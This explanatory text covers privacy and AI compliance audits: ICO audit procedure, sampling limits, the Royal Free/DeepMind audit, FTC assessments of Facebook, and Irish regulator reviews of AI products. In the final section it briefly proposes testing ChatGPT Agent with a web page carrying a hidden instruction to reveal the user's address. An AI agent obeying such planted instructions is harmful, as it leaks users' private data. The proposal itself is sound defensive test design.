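The second breach concerned the DPIA, which UK law also requires of police forces for high-risk processing. The police had written one that described the technology in some detail, but they had assumed that the scanning did not violate the right to private life. Since the court had found that it did, the DPIA had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or set out measures to deal with the excessive discretion. This defect followed from the first breach, so the case does not show that a poor DPIA alone would have made the scanning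 unlawful.

Third, the police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, although their duty to promote equality required them to. The supplier, NEC, treated its training data as a trade secret. The court understood the commercial reasons but held that the police could not meet their own duty by relying on the supplier. NEC is also CBP's supplier for Mobile Fortify. ICE states in the inventory that it did not test or evaluate the models itself and refers to CBP for those details, whereas the British court expected the force using the software to check it.

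The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, so the police could resume it once they had corrected the breaches. The chief constable called the ruling "a judgment that we can work with". The force suspended live scanning and wrote a new DPIA and narrower rules on watchlists and locations. The force and London's Metropolitan Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test the software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy by ethnicity or sex at the settings the police used, but at more lenient settings the software wrongly flagged black people more often.

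The lawsuit led the police to change how they used the system and to write better documents, but it did not reduce the number of people they scanned. South Wales Police was using the cameras again by May 2023, when it scanned crowds at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff. Police across England and Wales scanned almost 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, according to the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. But each person scanned may now be less likely to be falsely matched or arbitrarily put on a watchlist. Biometric Update reports that a UK court has since ruled that police use of live facial recognition does not violate human rights.

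## How a compliance audit is run

An auditor checking DHS's claim that it monitors Mobile Fortify sufficiently would ask who does the monitoring, read the records they kept and test some cases herself.

Suppose the data protection regulator audits the supplier of the retail chain's hiring tool a year after launch. If the supplier is in the UK and the audit is compulsory, the auditors will follow the ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, which covers the process from the first referral to the decision on enforcement.

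### Mandate, scope and access

The auditors first need the authority to examine the supplier. The *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the ICO audit an organisation that consents, or compel an audit by issuing an assessment notice. Most of its audits are voluntary. The ICO had issued 37 audit reports in 2024 when it launched a new audit framework that October, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches audit framework to aid organisations' compliance*.

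A compulsory audit usually starts with a referral from ICO staff who handle complaints or investigations. The audit department decides within two weeks whether the risks justify one. In one case the organisation had already agreed to a voluntary audit, but the ICO made it compulsory because of the number of high risks and people affected.

The supplier normally gets at least 28 days' notice, or seven if the matter is urgent, though the ICO can give less or none. The supplier can appeal to a tribunal. It can use the notice period to collect documents, but also to delete data it should already have deleted.

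The scope is the part of the supplier's work that the auditors examine, and the criteria are the standards they compare it with. Here, these might be data protection law, the supplier's contracts and its own retention policy. The ICO also has AI guidance, which *About this guidance* describes as a methodology for auditing AI applications.

Getting access to information causes the most trouble. The notice and its terms of reference must list the documents, staff and topics the auditors want, because the supplier can refuse anything that isn't listed. But if the auditors ask for things unrelated to a known risk, they give the supplier grounds for an appeal. They therefore have to settle most of the scope before they have seen the system. For example, if the ICO doesn't know that the supplier sends applications to another company that runs its language model, the auditors won't ask for the contract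 with that company.

The retail chain could also use its right under the GDPR to audit the supplier, but that audit would cover only the applications the chain sent, not the 200,000 older ones from other employers that the supplier used for training.

### Testing the design and the operation of a control

Auditors gather evidence from documents, interviews, logs and their own tests. Documents and interviews cost the least, and some audits use little else. In a compulsory audit, employees may bring lawyers to their interviews, and the auditors write up their notes quickly because a tribunal may need them as evidence.

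A control is a measure meant to prevent or detect a problem. An auditor tests its design by asking whether it would be good enough if everyone followed it, and tests its operation by checking whether people and software did what the design requires. The ICO does both, since it assesses an organisation's arrangements and how closely the organisation follows them.

The retail chain's log of opened applications could pass a test of operation but fail a test of design. It may record every application that a recruiter opens, but opening an application doesn't show that anyone read it. An auditor could get better evidence from the same log by calculating the time between opening and rejection.

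For the supplier, the tests might look like this:

| Control | Design test | Operating test |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests reach the training data | Does the procedure cover training sets and backups as well as the live database? | Trace a sample of requests through every copy |
| The supplier deletes prompts after 30 days | Does the rule also bind the company that runs the language model? | Find the oldest prompt in each company's logs |
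| Only approved staff can read applications | Does each job need the access it has? | Compare the access log with the staff list, including people who have left |
| Someone reviews the DPIA and tests the model before each new version | Would the tests catch a fault that affects only a small group? | Match every release date with a dated review and test result |

Deletion is the hardest of these for an AI system. Training data can be personal data even when it is difficult to tell whom it concerns, according to a Mondaq summary of the ICO's work on AI auditing. Suppose an applicant asks for deletion on 3 March and the supplier removes her application from the live database on 5 March. The last nightly backup that contains it expires 90 days later, on 3 June. The training set is a separate copy, so her application stays there unless someone removes it by hand or the deletion software covers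 it.

Even then, the current model was trained on her application. The auditor needs to know which model versions used it, when the supplier will replace them, and whether leakage tests support any claim that the model holds no personal data. The auditor can also test the whole process by submitting a fake application, asking the supplier to delete it, and looking for it in every copy.

The auditor can check every model version if the supplier releases only six a year, but she needs to sample deletion requests, which may number in the thousands.

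### What 25 clean cases prove

Private auditors often check about 25 cases of a control that operates many times a year. For example, if a supplier received 2,000 deletion requests, an auditor might trace 25 of them, chosen at random, and find no failures.

If a share p of all requests failed, each random case would pass with probability 1 − p, and all 25 would pass with probability (1 − p)^25. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, she sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

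p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 11%, which would mean that the supplier had kept the data of more than 200 people who asked for its deletion. If the rate were 5%, she would still have a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. Larger samples lower the limit, but slowly:

| Random cases checked, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
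|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If one of the 25 cases fails, the limit rises to about 18%, so an auditor has little evidence for dismissing the failure as a one-off mistake.

The calculation works only if the sample is random and comes from a complete list. A supplier that chooses the cases can choose good ones. If the auditor samples from a list of completed deletions, she will never find a request that someone forgot, so she should sample from the inbox where requests arrive.

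Software also tends to fail for a whole category of cases at once. Suppose the deletion software skips applications that came through one jobs website, and 2% of deletion requests involve those applications. A random sample of 25 requests has a 60% chance of containing none of them. The auditor would do better to add at least one request from each source to the random sample.

### From findings to follow-up

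A useful finding includes the criterion, the evidence and the gap between them. For example, an auditor might report that a supplier's policy is to delete prompts after 30 days, but that on 4 May the oldest stored prompt was 210 days old and the deletion software had last run on 5 November. The supplier can fix that fault at once, but it would have to guess what was wrong if the auditor only recommended that it "strengthen retention practices".

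The ICO's auditors share serious concerns at the end of each day, so the supplier can respond during the audit. They must not predict whether the ICO will take enforcement action, because a court might later hold the ICO to what they said. The supplier then receives a draft report and can challenge its facts, but the auditors should change it only if the supplier has evidence.

Management can accept or reject each recommendation in a voluntary audit, but the ICO may remove the option to reject in a compulsory one. When the ICO decides on enforcement, it considers how willing an organisation is to accept and correct problems, so managers have a reason to agree to recommendations even if they doubt they will carry them out. An audit may lead to an ordinary follow-up, a voluntary commitment to comply or enforcement action.

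Auditors usually sum up their findings in an overall opinion, which can hide individual weaknesses. In the ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust Data protection audit report* (2024), all three areas of a voluntary audit of the London hospital trust received "reasonable" assurance, the second-highest of four ratings. But the auditors made 35 recommendations, one urgent and 20 high priority. The trust did not regularly check all its processors, and it had no robust process for reviewing DPIAs when projects changed. The ICO based its opinion on selected policies and remote interviews, and warned that the ratings might not be comprehensive.

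The ICO normally follows up a voluntary audit after about six months, and it followed up this one, again with the trust's consent. But an ICO overview of police and criminal justice audits from October 2020 to March 2023 covers 16 audits and only nine follow-ups, though some of the audits may have been too recent for one. A follow-up also needs new evidence. If the supplier has revised its deletion procedure, the auditor can retest the design by reading the new version, but she has to trace new requests to find out whether it works.

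### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they can see | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The organisation's board or managers | The organisation | Potentially everything | The board and managers |
| Regulator, voluntary audit | The regulator, with the organisation's consent | The regulator | What both sides agreed | Both sides; the public may see a summary |
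| Regulator, compulsory audit | The regulator | Usually the regulator | What the notice lists | Both sides, and a tribunal if there is a dispute |
| Private firm | The audited company | The audited company | What the contract allows | The company, and customers who ask for it |
| Outsiders without access | Themselves | Their employer or donors | Public or leaked documents and the product's behaviour | Anyone |

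Internal auditors can return every month and know where the old databases are, but the people they criticise may influence their careers. A regulator has no such ties but can visit only a tiny share of organisations. A private firm that depends on the audited company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and researchers have run experiments to test whether this affects its audits.

These categories can overlap. The ICO can now use an assessment notice to make a UK organisation commission and pay for a report that helps the ICO investigate, according to the government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*. CMS's *UK data protection* dates this power to 5 February 2026. The power resembles the outside audits that Chinese regulators can order, and it gives the ICO more auditors without a larger budget. The ICO still has to define the questions tightly, because the organisation under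 investigation is paying for the report.

A customer or data provider can also write audit rights into a contract. In 2025, NHS England, which supplies health records to the research database UK Biobank, audited how Biobank handled them. The audit report lists the areas covered, such as data destruction, and states that the review of access control was limited.

### What private reports and certificates cover

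Companies that sell software usually prove their compliance with a private report or certificate. Three common kinds cover quite different things.

SOC 2 is a reporting standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for companies that handle other organisations' data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation, usually over three to twelve months. Security is always in scope but privacy is optional, so the hiring-tool supplier could have a favourable SOC 2 report even though no accountant had asked whether it trains models on job applications.

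ISO/IEC 27701 is an international standard for privacy management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage personal data. A certification body audits the system, and the certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks. Since the 2025 edition, organisations can use the standard without the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The certificate is evidence that an organisation has, for example, a process for handling deletion requests, but the auditor may have traced very few actual requests.

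Under Article 42 of the GDPR, an organisation can have specific processing operations certified against criteria approved by a national regulator or the EDPB. This comes closest to addressing what matters to applicants, because the certificate could cover the scoring itself. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the organisation must give the certifier access to the processing. Certification is voluntary and does not reduce the organisation's legal responsibility, but regulators take it into account when they set a fine.

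Before relying on any of these documents, the retail chain should check the date of each one and which system it describes. A certificate for the supplier's applicant database may not cover its training set, and a report from before the switch to a language model describes a different product.

### How scope decided the Royal Free audit

In September 2015 the Royal Free trust agreed to have DeepMind, Google's AI company, process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. Streams used a simple decision tree that is standard in the NHS, and no AI.

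The scrutiny began with outsiders who had no access: New Scientist published the data-sharing agreement in 2016, and an academic study publicised by the University of Cambridge called the mistakes in the deal "inexcusable". In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not adequately told patients that it would use their records to test the app. The trust could keep using Streams but had to commission an outside audit.

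Two sources describe that audit's subject differently. In its note on the ruling, *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), the law firm HSF Kramer expected the audit to cover the arrangements for the clinical safety test. In *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (2018), DeepMind's Dominic King described an audit of the trust's "current" arrangements with his company. The difference mattered because the 2017 ruling concerned the test.

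The trust hired the law firm Linklaters, whose report came out in June 2018. Linklaters concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful and that DeepMind used the records only to provide the app. It found nothing that cast doubt on the records' security. It also recommended changes, such as ending a 2016 memorandum about wider cooperation. This conclusion and the ICO's ruling, which Computer Weekly contrasted, could both be right, because the ICO had judged the trial and Linklaters judged the arrangements in 2018.

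The campaign group medConfidential objected that Linklaters had excluded any "historical review of issues arising prior to the date of our appointment". The lawyers had also expressly left open whether the trust could justify collecting 1.6 million records. According to medConfidential, DeepMind still held the data of over a million past patients, whom the app might never help, so the original collection was also a current issue.

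Linklaters' criteria caused a separate dispute. In August 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, asked Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on patient confidentiality, for her view (Denham, 2018, *Common law duty of confidentiality*). Caldicott rejected the report's central test, whether sharing the records would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience (National Data Guardian, 2018). She thought the test should be what a patient would reasonably expect. She also pointed out that Linklaters relied heavily on a 2000 case about anonymised data, decided before the Human Rights Act came into force.

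The verdict could depend on whether the auditors judged the use of records from the doctor's or the patient's point of view. A doctor may see nothing wrong with using records to test an app that could save lives, while a patient who once came in with a broken wrist may be surprised that Google's AI company has her file. Linklaters treated the testing of Streams as part of patients' direct care, for which the NHS can rely on implied consent. Caldicott disagreed, because clinicians could not rely on the app while they were testing it, but she welcomed the evidence that it helped clinicians find patients who needed attention.

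When the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust published the report in June, before Caldicott's letter, it said that it had accepted the ICO's findings and made improvements, and that the audit confirmed its compliance. Limiting the review to current practice was defensible, because the ICO had already ruled on the trial and people in hospital in 2018 needed to know whether their records were safe. In July 2019 the ICO recognised that the trust had done everything it had promised and that no concerns remained about "current processing". That conclusion left open whether the trust should have handed over 1.6 million records in the first place.

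### The accusations against Delve

Linklaters disclosed the limits of its audit in its report, so critics could find them, but readers cannot correct for tests that an auditor never did.

In March 2026, anonymous former customers accused Delve, an American start-up that uses AI to prepare companies for audits, of systematically fabricating reports. Delve had told Inc. magazine in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, and that drafts contained conclusions written in advance. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also reports an allegation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied the accusations, according to Inc.'s *The Delve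 Scandal*.

Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, because auditors use templates and small software companies often have similar controls. Conclusions written before any testing would be much more serious. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable, so the retail chain has a reason to read past the opinion on the first page of its supplier's report. It could ask the audit firm how it chose its samples, how many cases it checked and which failed.

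## Privacy assessments ordered by the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies on private firms to check the privacy programmes of companies it has accused of breaking their promises to users. The companies choose and pay these firms.

Typically, the FTC accuses a company of deceiving its users, and the company settles by accepting an order that lasts 20 years. The company must set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it after about six months and then every two years. The United States has no general privacy law, and a company rarely has to pay anything for a first offence unless its users lost money, but it can owe civil penalties if it breaks an order.

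Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011, and it took effect in 2012. The company picked the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, with the FTC's approval. PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain how they suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, and certify that they gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

### Why an assessment is weaker than an audit

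In 2012, David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that Google and Facebook were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Gray, a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, quoted him in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) and found that the assessors had done much less.

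An FTC assessment is a compliance audit in the broad sense, since an outside firm compares a company's programme with stated criteria, but that company largely writes the criteria. Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor who studied the early assessments in 2016, therefore objected to calling them audits. In accounting, he explained, the client defines the basis for an assessment, whereas an auditor applies an outside standard. A security expert whom Gray quotes compares a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the certifier only confirms that the athlete cleared it.

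The World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, argued in 2017 that FTC staff should not publicly call an assessment an audit, because the two are different.

### What PwC reported about Facebook

The FTC's original case against Facebook concerned apps that could obtain information about their users' friends, even though Facebook had told people they could limit who saw their information. An assessor therefore had good reason to look closely at what Facebook shared with other companies.

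| Period assessed | PwC's verdict on the controls | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Effective, with an exception concerning device makers | Facebook later changed the control |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Effective | An app collected the data that later reached Cambridge Analytica |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | Effective | Facebook learned that the app's developer had sold the data |
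| February 2017 to February 2019 | More critical | A whistleblower and journalists exposed the sale |

The exception in the first report concerned companies, such as the maker of the BlackBerry phone, that built their own versions of the Facebook app and had access to users' data. PwC found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether these partners followed its policies. The public version of the report omitted this finding, which became widely known only in November 2018, when the New York Times reported on a letter from Facebook to a US senator.

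After the exception, Facebook changed the control that PwC was testing. The change may have been an improvement if the new control made the company check its partners more closely. But a company can also pass its next assessment by promising less, and outsiders who see only a redacted report can't tell which happened.

The Cambridge Analytica data came from a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed in 2014. The app also collected data about their friends, which Facebook's rules then allowed, bringing the total to up to 87 million people. The developer broke the rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Facebook found out in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). Facebook asked for the data to be deleted and accepted written assurances that this had happened.

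PwC's next report, dated 12 April 2017, covered the period in which Facebook learned of the sale. PwC still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the redacted copy obtained by EPIC (2018). 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale or was required to.

PwC's 2019 report was more critical, but by then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating. The exception about device makers is better evidence that PwC could find fault with its client, because no outsider had raised the problem before PwC did.

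### What the FTC asked about

FTC staff read the reports and had doubts about their coverage of a different subject, Facebook's acquisitions. Emails released to EPIC (2018) show staff were concerned that the 2015 report did not demonstrate how Facebook had dealt with the effects of those acquisitions. In June 2015 they asked for PwC to verify this in detail for each one.

PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client". Facebook forwarded it to the FTC with its own letter, which described the company's privacy programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls (Facebook, 2015). PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. The affiliates' names are redacted, but Facebook had bought WhatsApp in 2014 and ran it separately, so PwC probably examined little of a service with hundreds of millions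 of users.

The FTC asked about acquisitions again in June 2017. Facebook replied that it had added a control for them in 2015 and that PwC had tested it. PwC replied that it had read Facebook's letter and found it consistent with the report. The readable parts of this correspondence do not mention Cambridge Analytica, although Facebook had known about the sale for more than a year.

Regulators who question an assessor through the company are unlikely to hear about disagreements between the two. In 2015, PwC did offer to speak to FTC staff directly.

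### Gray's criticism

Gray's main objection is that the assessments can be circular. PwC used an attestation, an examination in which the client's managers make formal assertions about their programme and the accountant gives an opinion on them. In Gray's caricature, management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify it. She points out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from something a company overlooked or failed to explain to users. Managers cannot make assertions about a problem they haven't noticed, so an assessor who starts from their assertions will rarely find it.

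For example, Google's assessments, also by PwC, tested seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. PwC confirmed, among other things, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its staff. It reported that it had "independently tested" each control, but Gray explains that in accounting a test can consist of asking employees questions. Hoofnagle doubted that a 22-page report could cover everything Google did with data across its many products.

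Gray also lists what she could not find in the reports:

- a map of where users' data went
- any check of whether users understood what they had agreed to
- a comparison of the company's practice with what its executives had promised in public
- known violations, such as Google's tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser, which the FTC was investigating during the period of the first assessment

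The missing map is probably the most serious gap, because without one an assessor may not know which databases and partners to examine. But Gray acknowledges that she worked from heavily redacted copies, so the full reports may have included some of these items. Her complaint about vague criteria applies less to Facebook, where PwC had 61 controls to test compared with Google's seven points, although PwC still did not report the sale of the data.

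Gray argues that assessors would be more reluctant to rely on managers' word if they expected the public to read the report without redactions, because doing so could damage the assessing firm's reputation. The companies would reply that a full description of their controls could help attackers or competitors. That might justify removing technical details, but it would hardly justify removing a finding that the company did not monitor its partners.

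### Her proposed reforms

Gray proposes that the FTC hire and direct the assessors and that the company being assessed pay them. She thinks the US law on how agencies handle money from outside their budgets does not prevent this arrangement, though the FTC might worry that it does. She also wants boards of directors to take responsibility for the assessments, assessors to examine credible complaints from consumer groups, and companies to face lower penalties if they report their own violations. She notes that a company currently has a reason to stay silent, because outsiders often never discover that it has misused data.

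The FTC could make some improvements without new powers. In 2017 it took action against Upromise, a college savings service, partly because the company's assessments were "impermissibly narrow in scope". The settlement let the FTC approve the scope and design of the next assessment in advance, as well as the assessor.

Gray also wants the FTC to make clear that a favourable assessment does not protect a company from enforcement. Commissioners disagreed about this in 2015, when the FTC penalised the identity protection company LifeLock over its data security. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault security that an outside assessor had approved. If the FTC adopted her view, a company could gain legal protection by choosing a lenient assessor, though the view has some appeal because a company that hires a qualified assessor expects to be able to rely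 on the result.

### The case for the assessors

PwC's defenders can argue that the FTC's order required an opinion on a programme of controls, not a search for every misuse of data. The words "operating with sufficient effectiveness" came from the order. Reasonable assurance is also less than a guarantee, since a company with good controls may still have a dishonest business partner.

PwC would also have been unlikely to find the quiz by chance. If Facebook had 100,000 apps and PwC examined a random sample of 100, the chance that the sample included the quiz would be 0.1%. Even if the sample had included the quiz, PwC would have seen an app collecting data that Facebook allowed it to collect in 2014. The developer sold the data outside Facebook's systems, where PwC could not see the sale.

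This explains why PwC did not discover the sale independently. By late 2015, it could instead have asked Facebook for a list of known violations by app developers and checked how the company had handled each one. In the Cambridge Analytica case, it would have found that Facebook had relied on written assurances and had not told the people affected. Facebook deserves most of the blame if it withheld the case when PwC asked. But if PwC never asked, its examination was poorly designed for an order that began with a complaint about apps.

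A court ruling suggests that the problem went beyond one dishonest developer. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $25 billion for deceiving consumers. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mathew found Facebook had been unable to investigate its apps thoroughly or enforce the deletion of data, largely because it kept poor records and had not vetted developers when it gave them access. He called its later investigation of apps "willfully ineffective".

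Meta plans to appeal. The judge was not ruling on PwC's work, and he had evidence that PwC may not have seen. But vetting developers and recording what data they receive are ordinary controls, and an assessor can test both by picking some developers and asking for their files.

### What the $5 billion settlement changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating the 2012 order and for other deceptive practices. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The settlement replaced the old order with a new one, also for 20 years, that dealt with several of Gray's complaints.

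The new assessor must base its conclusions on its own fact-gathering, sampling and tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC can approve or remove it, and Facebook may not mislead it. A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss its members on his own.

Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. Anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate risks personal civil and criminal penalties, so Zuckerberg has a reason to ask his staff for evidence before he signs. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. Meta later began to automate these reviews.

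Two of the five commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the company's structure or financial incentives, which he blamed for the violations. Better assessments cannot resolve that objection, because an assessor can check whether Facebook reviewed a new use of data, but Facebook still decides whether the extra advertising revenue is worth the risk.

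### Protiviti's first assessment

The consulting firm Protiviti, the first assessor under the new order, reported in 2021. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Protiviti concluded that Facebook had an "appropriately comprehensive" privacy framework and was committed to rebuilding its compliance structure. The firm found that Facebook had set up processes to obtain consent before creating face recognition templates. Facebook had also taken steps to stop its advertising business from using phone numbers that people had provided to secure their accounts. But Protiviti identified significant "gaps and weaknesses".

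This result is very different from PwC's 2017 report, and the requirement to test independently may be one reason among several. Protiviti was examining a programme that Facebook had only just rebuilt, under stricter terms and after a scandal that had embarrassed its predecessor. PwC had also become more critical by 2019, before the new order took effect. The public version of Protiviti's report is redacted, so outsiders cannot judge how serious each gap was or how quickly Facebook closed it.

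### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed new terms for the order, citing the gaps Protiviti had found and two sets of alleged broken promises. Facebook had announced in April 2018 that apps would lose access to a user's data if the user had not used them for 90 days, but it kept sharing data with some of these apps until June 2020. In its Messenger Kids app, coding errors let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Meta disputes the allegations.

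The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* would stop Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, including by using it to train algorithms or target advertising. Meta would need a map of all the personal data it stores, showing where each type came from, what the company uses it for and when it will delete it. It would have to add each new database to the map within 20 days. For products with material privacy risks, it would have to evaluate the safeguards within 60 days of launch and, within 90 days, add any that were missing. Companies that it acquires and runs as affiliates would have 45 days to comply with the order.

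The map would fill the gap Gray considered so important, and the deadline for affiliates would settle the question FTC staff asked PwC in 2015. If Meta kept these records, an assessor could compare the map with the company's actual databases, and the promised safeguards with what it had built.

Another term would give the assessor much more power by barring Meta from launching new products or services until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. A critical report would then have serious consequences for Meta, which PwC's reports never had. But any programme of this size has some weakness, so an assessor who took the wording literally might never let Meta launch anything. In practice, the assessor would probably have to decide which weaknesses were serious enough to block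 a launch, under great pressure from Meta, which pays it.

The proposal is still not in force. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding and found that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed (Mehrotra, 2024). In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the authority to modify such orders (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025).

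Meta had more success arguing that only the federal court that approved the settlement could change it. The trial judge had said he had no jurisdiction, but the appeals court disagreed in May 2025 and sent the case back to him. In April 2026, the government asked him to reject Meta's renewed request to stop the proceeding. It argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). In November, Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports. No decision appears to be public, so the 2020 order continues to apply.

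Protiviti's report gave the FTC grounds to act, but more than three years of litigation have not produced a new order. Meta could have closed or reopened many of the gaps in that time.

### Deleting models and banning their use

The FTC has also used stronger remedies than assessments in cases about AI and biometrics. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. If a company had to delete only the photos, it could still profit from the model it had trained on them.

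Deleting a model is a definite change to a system, unlike a favourable report about a privacy programme, but it can come too late to affect the company much. By the time Everalbum settled, it had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its latest face recognition model did not use the app's data. The FTC also relies mostly on the company's sworn statement that no copies remain.

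The FTC imposed both a deletion order and a ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in areas with many Black or Asian residents, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

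Under the December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. Before using a similar system after the ban, it would have to test the system's accuracy and check whether errors were more common for some groups.

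The order also required outside assessments every two years, but these covered Rite Aid's information security, not whether the system had misidentified customers. The ban addressed the problem of staff wrongly accusing people, but it came after Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

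## Changes made after reviews by regulators and large customers

The FTC's assessors examined Facebook's privacy programme long after the company had built its products. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often reviews an AI product before it launches in the EU. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC is their lead regulator under the GDPR. Governments and universities can put similar pressure on a company when buying its software, because they can refuse to sign the contract.

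### Ireland: about 180 AI products in five years

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reports in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) that it dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. A company sends in its plans and risk assessments, and the regulator's staff recommend changes. By May 2026, AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contact with controllers, and generative AI made up 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

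Most of the AI reviews led to recommendations. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision staff's "decisions", which are actually recommendations, involved transparency. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as to avoid helping fraudsters evade a detection tool. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, said that companies had accepted the recommendations "for the most part", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026).

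In its 2025 entry for an international privacy award, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) counted 97 recommendations to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. The count is a poor measure of how much the products changed, because one recommendation could be adding a link to a help page or removing millions of posts from a training set. The case descriptions in the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) are more useful.

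| Product | The DPC's concern | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Users learned too little about a new kind of tool | Clearer notices, a revised help page and advice to monitor the agent |
| Customer support chatbot (Etsy) | Customers were not clearly told what data it would use or for how long | A link on the opening screen and retention periods in the privacy policy |
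| Face recognition against scam adverts (Meta) | Public figures needed clearer information about the processing | Clearer notices and help pages |
| AI training on members' data (LinkedIn) | Transparency, the amount of data, sensitive data and users under 18 | Less data from a shorter period, more filters, better protection of minors and clearer notices |
| AI training on public posts (Meta) | Notices, objections and safeguards needed work | Longer notice, an easier objection form, and updated de-identification and filters |

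In the first three cases, the DPC reports changes only to what the companies told people. LinkedIn and Meta also changed how they would handle the data.

### What the review of ChatGPT Agent changed

ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing flights or booking a restaurant table. OpenAI told the DPC about its plans in February 2025. The regulator's staff read the DPIA and asked for a technical demonstration of the safeguards before OpenAI launched the agent in the EU that July.

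The demonstration let the DPC compare the DPIA with how the agent behaved, whereas the Spanish regulator appears to have judged Aena's documents without testing the technology. But a company that runs its own demonstration can choose tasks that go well. A harder test would send the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction to reveal the user's address, and check whether the agent follows it.

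OpenAI had already trained the agent to ask for confirmation before significant actions, such as completing a booking, so that safeguard did not come from the review. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) reports no change to what the agent could read or do, and no defect in the DPIA. The new advice to monitor the agent may still help, since a user who is watching can stop a mistaken purchase, but it leaves part of the safety work to the user. The DPC gives no figures on how many people read the notice or changed their behaviour.

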